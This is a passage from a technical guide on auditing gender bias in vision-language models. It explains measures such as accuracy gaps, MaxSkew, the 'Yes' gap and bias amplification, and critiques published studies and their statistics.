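Gustafson and colleagues could only infer a rough distribution of locations from places named in captions. Location matters because models can fail on unfamiliar customs. Schumann and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers trained on mostly Western images were more likely to misclassify pictures from the developing world, including those of bridegrooms. Nearly half of FHIBE's images come from Africa, so it covers some of the places that web datasets neglect.

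A dataset can lack images of one group in a setting where it shows other groups. Dora Zhao and colleagues found that sinks, potted plants and toothbrushes appeared more than 13 times as often with lighter-skinned people as with darker-skinned people, although lighter-skinned people were in only about seven times as many images. If a dataset has too few images of darker-skinned women in bathrooms, auditors could miss a captioning model's failures on them.

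### What to do about small groups

Pooling roles gives each gender more images, but it can hide a gap in accuracy or create a false one. If a model does better on female dancers than male ones, and better on male gardeners than female ones, the two gaps may cancel out. Now suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of nurses and 60 per cent of carpenters, whatever their gender. If the test has 90 female nurses and 10 female carpenters, and the reverse for men, the model scores 87 per cent on women and 63 per cent on men.

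Calculating the gap in each role and then averaging the gaps avoids this second problem. With 39 roles and a 16-point margin for each, the average gap has a margin of about 2.5 points. The average can show whether the gaps generally favour women or men, but gaps in opposite directions still cancel out, so the auditor should also report the corrected variance of the gaps.

Discarding images to equalise the groups makes the estimate of the accuracy gap between them less precise. FACET has 87 female and 1,115 male guitarists. If a model is 80 per cent accurate on both groups, the margin of error on the gap is 8.7 points, but it rises to 11.9 if the auditor keeps only 87 of the men. Discarding images also does not remove other differences between the pictures of women and men. To get an overall score that weights both genders equally, the auditor can keep every image and average the two groups'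 scores.

**Borrowing strength** means using results from related groups to improve the estimate for a small one. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) does this with a regression that has a term for each attribute, such as "woman" or "over 80", and one for each full combination. A penalty pulls the terms towards zero unless the data support them. Each group keeps its own score if there is no penalty, while a very large penalty gives every group the same score. The method chooses a penalty between these extremes by testing how well the regression predicts data left out of the fit at different penalty sizes.

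Herlihy and colleagues tested their regression on hospital records from a sample of 5,000 patients, which included 2,689 women but only six Hispanic women over 80. The regression was much more accurate than scoring each group separately when groups had 25 or fewer patients, and its confidence intervals were up to 20 per cent narrower. Two older methods that pull group scores towards an average did about as well, but they have no standard way of producing confidence intervals. The tests used medical and speech data, so the regression would probably help with image audits too, but this is unproven.

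The main danger of borrowing information from other groups is that it can hide a problem specific to one combination of gender and skin tone. In Gender Shades, Microsoft's error rate was 0.0 per cent for lighter-skinned men, 1.7 for lighter-skinned women and 6.0 for darker-skinned men. If the effects of gender and skin tone simply added together, the rate for darker-skinned women would have been 7.7 per cent, but it was 20.8. With only a few pictures of darker-skinned women, the regression would probably have pulled its estimate towards 7.7. An auditor who uses this method should show the group's own score and number of images beside the estimate.

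Even with borrowing, there may be too little data to draw any conclusion. Herlihy and colleagues detected no difference between groups in how often the hospital model missed high-risk patients. But because the intervals were so wide, the researchers attributed this result to the small sample size and did not conclude that the miss rates were equal.

Collecting more images is the only remedy that adds information about the group itself. At FACET's ratio of female to male firefighters, an auditor would have to label more than 27,000 firefighters to find 1,000 women. Searching for "female firefighter" would be quicker but would probably return more posed and promotional pictures, which may be easier for a model than ordinary ones. Paying participants avoids the search, but FHIBE cost roughly $74 per released image. At that rate, images of 1,000 women and 1,000 men would cost about $148,000 for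 one role and about $7.7 million for all 52 FACET roles. Most auditors will have to choose a few roles that matter for the model's intended use and collect enough images for those.

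## Choosing and computing a measure of the gender gap

Accuracy on women minus accuracy on men is a good measure when a task has a right answer. But an image search for "engineer" can return mostly men and still be perfectly accurate if every result shows a real engineer. An auditor should first decide which harm matters, then choose a measure that tracks it.

| Harm | Measure | What the auditor needs |
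|---|---|---|
| The model misses things in pictures of one gender | Accuracy or recall gap | Correct labels for each picture |
| Search results leave out one gender | Skew | A target share for each gender |
| The model calls a woman "he" or a man "she" | Pronoun gap | Perceived gender or, better, pronouns |
| The model attributes traits or jobs to people because of their gender | "Yes" gap | Questions that a photograph cannot answer |
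| The model exaggerates an imbalance in its training data | Bias amplification | Labels for the training data |

Some studies subtract men's scores from women's and others do the reverse, so an auditor has to check which convention each study uses before comparing gaps. In the accuracy gaps below, a positive figure means higher accuracy for women.

### Accuracy and recall gaps

Recall is the share of the real cases that a model finds:

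recall = cases found ÷ cases present

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, imagine a dataset in which 30 of 40 women and 10 of 40 men are painting. Two models could be right about every man but make different mistakes about women.

| | Women painting, found | Women not painting, labelled as painting | Recall gap | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 0 points | −25 points |
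| Model B | 20 of 30 | 0 of 10 | −33 points | −25 points |

Model A labels every woman as painting, which is the stereotype in this dataset, yet its recall gap is zero. Both models have the same accuracy gap, although Model B's mistakes go against the stereotype. An auditor has to report false alarms as well as recall to tell the two models apart.

As with the roles in FACET, gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in an average over many classes. In *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities*, Hall, Gustafson and colleagues (2023) tested CLIP and two other models, now old, that build on it: Detic, which detects objects, and LSeg, which labels every pixel. They calculated a gap for each of 408 kinds of object, using 25,215 pictures from Visual Genome, a collection with detailed object labels.

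Their score was average precision. To compute it for neckties, sort the pictures by the model's necktie score. At each picture that really contains a necktie, calculate the share of pictures so far that contain one, then average these shares. If the neckties are in the first, second and fourth pictures, the result is:

(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) ÷ 3 = 0.92

All three models did clearly better with women for some objects and with men for others. Averaging over all objects largely cancelled these gaps and made the models look unbiased. The gap exceeded 5 points in the same direction in both Visual Genome and COCO for 20 objects with CLIP and 15 with Detic, though for some other objects it reversed between the datasets.

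Average precision has its own weakness, because it tends to be higher for more common objects. If neckties appear in 20 per cent of the pictures of men and 2 per cent of the pictures of women, ranking the pictures at random gives scores of about 0.20 and 0.02. A gap in favour of men for neckties, one of the study's examples, could therefore come partly from how often neckties appear in each group's pictures.

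Hall, Gustafson and colleagues also compared calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is 80 per cent confident about neckties on women but right only 60 per cent of the time, its calibration error is 20 points. Detic and LSeg had different calibration errors for women and men on many objects. This matters when a product shows only the labels above a certain confidence, since the same cut-off will then let through more mistakes for one gender. (The study's text describes a larger error for men as better calibration for men, which contradicts its own definition.)

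### Skew in search results

For a search, the auditor compares each gender's share of the top results with a target share:

skew = ln(share of the top results ÷ target share)

MaxSkew is the larger of the two skews. If 700 of the top 1,000 results show men and the target is an equal split, the skew for men is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5), or 0.34, and the skew for women is ln(0.3 ÷ 0.5), or −0.51. MaxSkew is therefore 0.34. It is 0 for an even split and 0.69 if all the results show one gender.

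The target is a choice, and researchers make it differently. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) uses equal shares, while *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (2024) uses each gender's share of the image pool. The choice can reverse a result. Here are two searches of a pool in which 70 per cent of the pictures show men:

| Top results | MaxSkew, equal target | MaxSkew, pool target |
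|---|---|---|
| 70% men, like the pool | 0.34, towards men | 0 |
| 50% men | 0 | 0.51, towards women |

If the target is equal shares, a model that ignores gender gets a bad score just because the pool contains more men. The pool target avoids this. *Balancing the Picture* (2023), which adjusts for the pool's gender mix, found that MaxSkew changed little between balanced and unbalanced sets of COCO images. But under the pool target, a mostly male page of results counts as fair if the pool is mostly male, which doesn't help a user looking for female engineers.

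The pool's size also limits MaxSkew. If the pool contains only 600 men and 600 women, the top 1,000 results can include at most 600 of either gender, so MaxSkew cannot exceed 0.18 however biased the model is. Scores from different pools are therefore not comparable. For example, *SANER* (2024), which presents a method for reducing bias in CLIP, reports that the original CLIP had an average MaxSkew for occupation searches of 0.337 on FairFace and 0.187 on PATA, another set of pictures of people. These scores correspond to roughly 70 and 60 per cent of the results showing one gender, although the model was the same.

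### VisoGender and the choice of pronoun

*VISOGENDER* (Siobhan Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023) is a test set with two scores, one for pronouns and one for searches. (Melissa Hall led the study on Detic and LSeg.) The set has 690 pictures covering 23 occupations. Each occupation has ten pictures of one person with an object, such as a doctor with a stethoscope, and 20 of two people, such as a doctor with a patient. Half the workers in the one-person pictures look like women and half like men, and the two-person pictures include five of each combination of apparent genders.

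This balance means a model can't score well by guessing the usual gender for each job. It also limits the choice of jobs. The team dropped plumbers, for example, because they could not find five suitable pictures of a female plumber with a male client.

In the pronoun test, the model chooses between "the doctor and her patient" and "the doctor and his patient".

| Model | One person: accuracy | Gap | Two people of different genders: accuracy | Gap |
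|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92% | +14 points | 36% | +35 points |
| BLIP-2 | 92% | +9 points | 60% | −9 points |
| GIT | 96% | +7 points | 48% | +47 points |
| FILIP | 41% | −6 points | 50% | −37 points |

A model can have a small gap because it is equally inaccurate for both genders. FILIP, a CLIP-type model, has the smallest one-person gap in the table, but its accuracy is below the 50% expected from random guessing. A large gap can arise when a model tends to choose the same pronoun regardless of the image. If it always chose "her", it would be right about every woman and wrong about every man, a gap of 100 points. The auditor should therefore report the accuracy for each gender beside the gap.

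The test also forces the models to choose a gendered pronoun. When the team added "their" as an option, CLIP chose it for 17 per cent of the pictures and BLIP-2 for 1 per cent.

### When two measures rank models differently

VisoGender's search test gives the model a neutral caption, such as "the doctor and their patient", and has it rank the 20 two-person pictures for that occupation. One score for the ranking is MaxSkew. Another is Bias@5, the number of men minus the number of women in the top five results, divided by five. It is positive when the top five include more men than women.

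Suppose two models each run two searches and return these results:

| | "Engineer" | "Secretary" | Average Bias@5 | Average MaxSkew@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 men, 2 women | 3 men, 2 women | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Model B | 5 men | 5 women | 0 | 0.69 |

Model A is more biased than Model B on Bias@5, where Model B scores as perfectly fair, but Model B gets the worst possible score on MaxSkew. The measures disagree because Bias@5 has a direction, so opposite stereotypes cancel out, while MaxSkew counts both. Bias@5 is better for finding out whether women appear less often overall, and MaxSkew is better for finding out whether the model separates jobs by gender.

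The same disagreement occurs in the VisoGender results. CLIP has a higher Bias@5 than SLIP, another CLIP-type model (0.11 against 0.06), but a lower MaxSkew@5 (0.27 against 0.32). Both models score 0.19 on a third measure, NDKL, which compares the results with an even split and gives more weight to the top places.

Neither ranking is very useful here. Five results cannot split evenly between men and women, so even a model that picks at random has a MaxSkew@5 above zero. If it picks from ten men and ten women, its MaxSkew@5 averages about 0.28, so CLIP's 0.27 is not evidence of bias. Bias@10, which uses the top ten results, is more informative. CLIP's was 0.16, while the average Bias@10 varied around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 when the team drew the results at random 3,000 times.

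CLIP returned more men in searches but was better at choosing pronouns for women. Both findings are sound, but neither is well summarized as "biased towards men" or "biased towards women". Caption wording also matters. When the team put the patient before the doctor in the caption, SLIP's Bias@5 went from 0.06 to −0.18.

### The "Yes" gap

Question-answering models often answer questions that no photograph can settle, such as "Is this person selfish?" The "Yes" gap is the difference in how often the model agrees:

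"Yes" gap = share of women who get a "yes" − share of men who get a "yes"

If the model answers "yes" for 12 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men, the gap is −8 points.

Girrbach and colleagues, in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024), used this measure on 22 open models with 1 to 34 billion parameters. They took 5,000 pictures of adults from FairFace, MIAP, PHASE and PATA, after removing those in which a model could recognise the person's job. They asked about 20 personality traits, 21 work skills and 40 occupations, using many wordings and offering the options "yes", "no" and "unsure" each time.

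The team compared the average probability that the model gave to "yes" for pictures of women and of men, rather than counting its answers. This measure detects differences too small to change the answer, so a user may not see the gap. It also requires access to the probabilities, which companies generally do not provide for models they run on their own servers. An auditor of such a model can count the answers instead.

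All 22 models had significant gender gaps for more than 65 per cent of the traits. They linked "moody", "arrogant" and "stubborn" more with men, but also "humble". Among skills, they linked "lead" and "work under pressure" more with men, and "multitask" and "communicate effectively" more with women. For occupations, the models that showed bias mostly matched the gender split in the US labour market, linking construction workers and carpenters with men and nurses and secretaries with women. Three of the InternVL2 models, among the newest and most capable in the study, had significant gaps for over 80 per cent of occupations, while most of the older LLaVA-1.5 models had them for under 40 per cent.

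These percentages are a weak basis for ranking models, because they reflect how many gaps are statistically significant and ignore their size. A model with a 3-point gap on all 20 traits could score 100 per cent, while one with a 30-point gap on ten traits and none on the others would score 50 per cent. The percentage also rises with the number of pictures, because smaller gaps become significant when there are more pictures. An auditor should publish the size of each gap.

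The measure has a deeper problem when "unsure" is the only right answer. Consider how three models might answer the question about selfishness:

| | "Yes" for women | "Yes" for men | "Unsure" for everyone else? | "Yes" gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | No, it says "no" | 0 points |
| Model B | 0% | 4% | Yes | −4 points |
| Model C | 0% | 0% | Yes | 0 points |

Model A treats women and men alike but makes an unfounded judgement about every person. Model B makes such judgements about 2 per cent of people, if there are equal numbers of women and men, yet it has the larger gap. Only Model C answers correctly. A "Yes" gap therefore measures unequal treatment, not whether the answers are justified, and an auditor should always report how often the model says "unsure". In the study by Girrbach and colleagues, the average share of "unsure" answers ranged from 9 per cent for the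 LLaVA-1.5 models to 31 per cent for Phi-3.5-Vision.

Forcing a model to guess gender, with no option to be unsure, can produce a bias that would not appear in ordinary use, as it did with the faceless workers in the test by Marin-Llobet and colleagues. Open descriptions better reflect the captions people will see, but forced guesses are useful for testing a product that makes the model choose, such as a form with only two boxes.

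### Bias amplification

A model trained on pictures in which twice as many women as men cook may do more than reproduce that ratio. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, in the 2017 study that labelled COCO from its captions, proposed a way to measure the exaggeration:

amplification = gender's share in the model's predictions − gender's share in the training data

They also trained a model on imSitu, a set of pictures labelled with activities. Women were 66 per cent of the people cooking in the training data and 84 per cent in the model's predictions, an amplification of 18 points. For each activity, the team took the gender with more than half the pictures and measured the change in its share. The average change across activities was 5 points.

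The formula uses the model's predictions of both gender and activity, so it combines mistakes about gender with mistakes about activity. For example, a test set might contain 600 women and 600 men, with 200 of the women and 100 of the men cooking.

- **Model A** finds every picture of cooking, but labels 52 of the 100 men in them as women.
- **Model B** gets everyone's gender right, but labels 52 women who are doing something else as cooking, and misses 52 of the men who cook.

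Both models report 252 women and 48 men cooking, or 84 per cent women, so the 2017 measure gives both an amplification of 17 points. Wang and Russakovsky proposed a directional version that keeps the two mistakes apart:

effect of gender on activity = P(model says "cooking" | woman) − P(cooking | woman)

effect of activity on gender = P(model says "woman" | cooking) − P(woman | cooking)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(cooking | woman) is the share of women who are cooking. The full measure averages these changes over all genders and activities, and reverses the sign for pairs that occur together less often than expected by chance.

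| | 2017 measure | Effect of gender on activity | Effect of activity on gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 17 points | 0 points | 17 points |
| Model B | 17 points | 9 points | 0 points |

The two results require different remedies. Model A's developers could stop predicting gender, which few products need. That would not help Model B, which has to get better at recognising cooking.

The directional version also corrects for how many women and men a dataset contains. In COCO, 56 per cent of the pictures with ovens show men, so the 2017 measure treats ovens as a male object. But men appear in about 71 per cent of all pictures, which means ovens appear with women more often than expected. When a model strengthened the link between women and ovens, the 2017 measure recorded this as a 10-point reduction in bias.

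Wang and Russakovsky also reanalysed the 2017 predictions for COCO and found that most of the apparent amplification of stereotypes came from a general tendency to predict "man". The model labelled 75.6 per cent of people as men, when the true share was 71.2 per cent. When they adjusted the cut-off for "man" until the shares matched, the average amplification fell from 4 points to 0.1.

Both measures can fail on balanced data. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, give the example of a dataset with equal numbers of women and men cooking, in which only the women wear hairnets. A model may learn to associate hairnets with both women and cooking, but the measures can report zero because the labels show no imbalance to amplify. Their alternative trains a second model to predict the activity from gender, or the reverse, and compares how well this works on the true labels and on the audited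 model's predictions:

DPA = (predictability in the model − predictability in the data) ÷ (sum of the two)

The result lies between −1 and 1. If predictability rises from 0.60 to 0.75, DPA is 0.15 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.11. But any rise from zero, even to 0.001, gives the maximum of 1, so the auditor should also publish the two predictability values.

A model that reproduces the 2:1 ratio exactly has an amplification of zero but can still be biased. The choice of baseline also affects the result, which matters especially when the training data are secret and the auditor has to use another baseline. Wang and Russakovsky measured how strongly occupations affected a text model's choice of pronoun. For the same outputs, amplification was 14 points relative to an equal split and −13 points relative to US employment figures.

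### Results for models from 2025 and 2026

*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested six open models on pronouns and captions. (Tong Xiang led this study, and Alice Xiang led FHIBE.) The table shows the accuracy gaps for three models from 2025 and, for comparison, Phi-3.5-Vision from 2024. DCI is a set of pictures with very detailed captions.

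| Model | Pronouns, one person | Pronouns, two people | Captions, COCO | Captions, DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +2.9 | +3.6 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | −4.4 | −3.4 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −27.5 | −45.4 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | +13.0 | +35.9 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Tong Xiang and colleagues conclude that testing a model on one dataset or task is not enough to diagnose its bias. The results for pronouns and captions support this, since MiniCPM-o and Phi-3.5 have large gaps in one and almost none in the other. The changes in the gap's direction between COCO and DCI, which they also cite, are much weaker evidence because DCI has only 119 pictures of each gender, so one picture accounts for 0.8 points. The one-person pronoun gaps for Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 amount to two and three pictures, respectively.

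The caption gaps are small partly because the team counted neutral captions as correct. A model that always wrote "a person" would have no errors and no gap. These results show that current models rarely use the wrong gendered word in captions, but not that they describe women and men the same way.

The prompt can affect the gap more than the choice of model does. When the team added eight captioned example pictures of women to the prompt, MiniCPM-o's one-person gap went from −27.5 to +27.2 points.

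Commercial models raise a different difficulty because they decline many questions about people. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 300 questions from the "Yes" gap benchmark. GPT-5 gave no usable answer to 97 per cent of them, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 98 per cent. Models should decline to say whether a stranger is selfish, but these refusals leave the auditor only about nine GPT-5 answers to compare.

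Hirota and colleagues attached a FairFace portrait as the user's own photo, then gave the model tasks unrelated to the photo, which were to write a story about an imaginary person, explain a technical term or answer exam questions. They compared the results for female and male users on the characters' jobs and other traits, how technical the explanations were, and how many exam answers were right. The scores run from 0 for no difference to 100 for the largest possible difference.

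| Model | Stories | Explanations | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.6 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.6 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 35.1 | 10.4 | 2.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

Here too the ranking depends on the task. InternVL3.5-14B wrote the most biased stories of the 20 models in the study, but its explanations differed less between women and men than GPT-5's did. The stories followed stereotypes, with more mechanics for male users and more nurses for female users. As with MaxSkew@5, chance alone pushes these scores above zero, so the small differences in the last two columns may mean little.

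Neither study tested a Gemini model or any model released in 2026. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only with text. It compared how readily each model matched stereotypically feminine phrases with men and stereotypically masculine phrases with women. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched feminine phrases with men much more readily than masculine phrases with women, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 showed no significant difference. A model's image network can add biases of its own, so an auditor who needs a gender gap for one of these models, or a newer one, will have to measure it with photographs.

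## Separating gender from the rest of the photograph

Suppose the women in a dataset mostly hold handbags and the men mostly hold tennis rackets. An auditor asks two models whether each person looks athletic. Both answer "yes" for 32 per cent of the women and 68 per cent of the men, a gap of 36 percentage points.

| "Yes" answers | 80 women with handbags | 20 women with rackets | 20 men with handbags | 80 men with rackets | Gap |
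|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% | −36 points |
| Model B | 32% | 32% | 68% | 68% | −36 points |

Model A responds only to the object, and Model B responds only to the person's apparent gender. Both have the same overall gap, so an auditor cannot tell from the gap which kind of model they are testing. The handbags and rackets are spurious features because they correlate with gender in this dataset but are not part of a person's gender.

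### Direct and total effects

Gender can affect a model's answer along two paths:

- perceived gender → answer
- perceived gender → objects and background → answer

The direct effect is how much the answer would change if the person looked like the other gender and nothing else in the photograph changed. It includes only the upper path. The total effect includes both paths, so it is the difference in the answer between women and men in the scenes where they actually appear. Both models have a total effect of −36 points, but the direct effect is zero for Model A and −36 points for Model B.

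An audit of how well a photo library tags pictures of women should measure the total effect, including mistakes caused by the background, because wrong tags are just as bad for the women whatever caused them. The total effect depends on the scenes in the dataset, so a gap measured on COCO's sports fields may not hold for a library of office portraits. The claim that a model treats people differently because they look like women is about the direct effect, and it needs evidence that rules out the scene as the cause.

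The auditor also has to decide which parts of a photograph count as part of a person's perceived gender. A skirt is an object in the scene, but it is also one of the reasons a viewer perceives someone as a woman. The direct effect of perceived gender will be larger if it includes clothes than if clothes count as part of the scene, so auditors should report which definition they use.

### How much of the picture reveals gender

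Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, trained models to tell pictures of women from pictures of men after removing part of each picture. They used COCO, with gender labels from the captions, and Open Images, with the MIAP labels. They scored each model by the probability that it would rank a random picture of a woman as "more female" than a random picture of a man, so random guessing scores 50 per cent.

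| What the model received | COCO | Open Images |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93% | 81% |
| The picture with a rectangle covering the person | 71% | 63% |
| Only a white rectangle in the person's place | 58% | 62% |
| Only a list of the labelled objects | 75% | 63% |
| Only the average colour of the picture | 58% | 59% |

Average colour helps predict gender because many men in these pictures are on grassy sports fields, while women more often appear close up. Among COCO's objects, skateboards, ties and snowboards were the strongest predictors of men, and hair driers, handbags and teddy bears were the strongest predictors of women. Even ten randomly chosen objects gave a score of 58 per cent.

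Covering a person with a rectangle still reveals the person's size. In COCO's training pictures, women fill 18 per cent of the image on average and men 13 per cent. On Open Images, a model predicting gender from the rectangle alone scored almost as well as one also given the surroundings, so the background there may add little, though it clearly adds something in COCO.

These links extend beyond one collection. A model trained on COCO pictures with the person covered scored 61 per cent on Open Images. Meister and colleagues stress, however, that a link between gender and the background does not show that a given model uses it, or that it does any harm. Testing whether a model uses the link requires changing the background and checking whether the model's answers change.

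### Changing the scene and measuring again

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) did this for COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*. They first checked each dataset for spurious features by training classifiers to predict gender from one kind of information at a time. They used equal numbers of women and men, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| Accuracy from | COCO-gender | FACET | MIAP | PHASE |
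|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | 76% | 71% | 73% | 81% |
| Background, with the person blacked out | 61% | 62% | 58% | 66% |
| Colour | 56% | 57% | 58% | 68% |
| Lighting | 51% | 50% | 52% | 60% |

Objects are the strongest clue in all four datasets. Annotators may have used the objects to choose the gender label, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because PHASE's annotators saw only the cropped figure and PHASE has the highest accuracy.

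The list of objects can include clothes as well as surroundings, though. An example in the study has "skirt" and "shoe" beside "tennis racket", so some of the 71 to 81 per cent comes from clothing. The list also comes from Detic, the detector that Melissa Hall's team found to work better with women for some objects and with men for others. If Detic misses neckties on women, its list will reveal gender more clearly than the photographs' actual contents do.

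The team then made altered copies of the pictures by shifting the hue or brightness, blacking out 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the detected objects, or blurring everything except the person. People shown 200 heavily altered pictures still gave the original gender label at least 99.5 per cent of the time, so gender remained recognisable.

For question-answering models, the team measured the "Yes" gap across questions about traits, skills and occupations. For CLIP-type models, they measured MaxSkew in the top 1,000 search results. They compared the scores before and after each alteration with this formula:

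relative change = |original score − new score| ÷ |original score| × 100%

If a gap shrinks from 4 points to 3, the relative change is 25 per cent. The table gives the median and the largest change for the mildest version of each alteration, across all models and datasets with a published figure.

| Mild alteration | Question-answering models: median | Largest | CLIP-type models: median | Largest |
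|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue shifted | 3% | 23% | 1% | 1% |
| Brightness shifted | 2% | 6% | 1% | 3% |
| A tenth of objects blacked out | 19% | 49% | 13% | 22% |
| Background lightly blurred | 20% | 175% | 13% | 43% |

Removing a few objects or the background's detail therefore changes a typical score by between an eighth and a fifth. The 175 per cent figure in the study's summary is an extreme case.

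The alterations also changed how the models ranked by bias. On FACET, Qwen2-VL ranked as the least biased question-answering model on the original pictures, but as the second most biased after Hirota and colleagues blacked out objects. They conclude that current tests largely measure how models respond to spurious features, rather than measuring gender bias.

### Does the evidence support that conclusion?

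The relative change becomes very large when the original score is close to zero. A "Yes" gap that grows from 0.006 to 0.015 rises by 150 per cent but by less than one percentage point, while one that grows from 0.10 to 0.15 rises by only 50 per cent but by five points. The second change matters far more to the people in the pictures. The team left out scores below 0.005 for this reason, but a score of 0.006 would still be included.

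The original scores, which stand in the appendix to *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, show how small most of the changes were. The 175 per cent belongs to mPLUG-Owl3 on COCO-gender, whose gap grew from 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points. The FACET ranking rests on even smaller differences:

| "Yes" gap on FACET, ignoring direction | Original pictures | 30% of objects blacked out |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2.5 | 0.00 points | 0.00 points |
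| Qwen2-VL | 0.65 | 1.10 |
| EAGLE | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.62 | 0.73 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 1.70 | 1.47 |

Qwen2-VL comes first only because the ranking leaves out InternVL-2.5, whose relative change is undefined. Its lead over the next two models is less than a tenth of a point. If a model's rate of "yes" answers varied from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 10 points, each gap would have a margin of error of about 0.27 points. The three models would then be practically tied at the start, and a change in their order would mean little. (The study also gives Qwen2-VL's relative change as 2.49 per cent with a fifth of the objects blacked out. Its gap went from 0.65 to 1.20 points, which is about 85 per cent, so the published figure is probably a mistake.)

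Each of these scores is also a signed average over 81 questions, so opposite stereotypes can cancel out, as they do in Bias@5. "Least biased" here means only that a model answers "yes" about equally often for women and men overall.

The scores for CLIP-type models are a better basis for the team's conclusion, because opposite stereotypes do not cancel out in MaxSkew and the original values are well above zero. The largest mild change, 43 per cent, came from blurring the backgrounds in PHASE, which raised average MaxSkew from 0.18 to 0.25. For a single search, that would mean the share of results showing one gender rose from about 60 to 64 per cent, a real difference but a much smaller one than "43 per cent" suggests.

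The formula also discards the direction of the change, which is informative for these models. Blacking out a tenth of the objects lowered MaxSkew in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, as an auditor would expect if objects were causing part of the skew. Lightly blurring the background raised MaxSkew in all 20, although removing background detail should have lowered it if the background had been causing the skew. Perhaps the person stands out more against a blurred background, so the model responds more to the person's gender, which would mean that the original scenes were hiding some of the bias.

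### The alteration may disturb the model

Black patches and heavy blur are uncommon in ordinary photographs, and a model may respond to the damage itself. Suppose a model answers "yes" for 10 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men. Black patches lower its confidence, so it switches to "unsure" in half the cases where it would have answered "yes". The rates fall to 5 and 10 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5, a relative change of 50 per cent. This can happen even if women and men in the dataset have the same objects around them.

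Hirota and colleagues cite lighting as evidence against this explanation, because lighting reveals little about gender and changing it had little effect. But their mildest shift changes brightness by at most 10 steps on a scale of 256, which does much less damage to a picture than a black patch does. Colour gives a better comparison. In PHASE, colour predicts gender more accurately than the background does, yet shifting the hue usually changed the scores less than blurring the background did. The change in scores probably depends on how severely the team altered the pictures as well as on how strongly the feature is associated with gender.

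Across all the tests, the correlation between how strongly objects were linked with gender and how much the gap changed was 0.31 for question-answering models and 0.54 for CLIP-type models. The strength of the link therefore accounts for about 10 and 29 per cent of the variation respectively. An auditor can check whether the missing objects caused the change by blacking out patches of the same size that contain no objects. If the gap changes just as much, the missing objects were not the cause.

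The study gives good evidence that bias scores depend on more than the people in the pictures, but it doesn't show that the scores measure spurious features instead of gender bias. When the team blacked out 30 per cent of the objects in COCO-gender, the smallest CLIP model's MaxSkew fell from 0.126 to 0.098. Most of the skew remained, but most of the objects were also still visible. An auditor who wants to measure the total effect has no reason to remove the objects.

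### Why balancing is not enough

One remedy is to make each object equally common in photographs of women and men. In the opening example, the auditor could use 50 photographs with handbags and 50 with rackets for each group. Model A's gap would then disappear, while Model B's would stay at −36 points.

This works when the auditor knows which feature matters and has labels for it. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Tianlu Wang and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when there are many features and only some have labels. They trained models to recognise objects in COCO and activities in imSitu, first on the original data and then on subsets in which each label appeared about equally often with women and men.

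They then trained a second model to guess the person's gender from the correct labels alone, and a third to guess it from the first model's output. High accuracy means the labels or the output reveal gender.

| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Gender guessed from correct labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
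| Gender guessed from model's output | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Excess over a model with only random errors | 9.9 points | 10.4 points | 20.5 points | 21.6 points |

Balancing removed nearly all the information about gender from the labels but much less from the models' output. The last row compares each model with a hypothetical model with the same accuracy that makes its mistakes at random. By this measure, balancing did not reduce the amplification.

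Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled features cause the bias. If children often appear in pictures of cooking, a model may treat a child as a sign of cooking. Children also appear with women more often than with men, so the model may predict cooking too often for women, even when equal numbers of women and men cook in the training data.

The excess is an imperfect measure because the team guessed gender from detailed scores for the model but from yes-or-no labels for the dataset. A score of 0.4 for "handbag" carries more information than "no handbag", so some of the excess may come from this difference. The difference should affect the original and balanced data in much the same way, so the finding that balancing barely helped is more reliable than the size of the excess.

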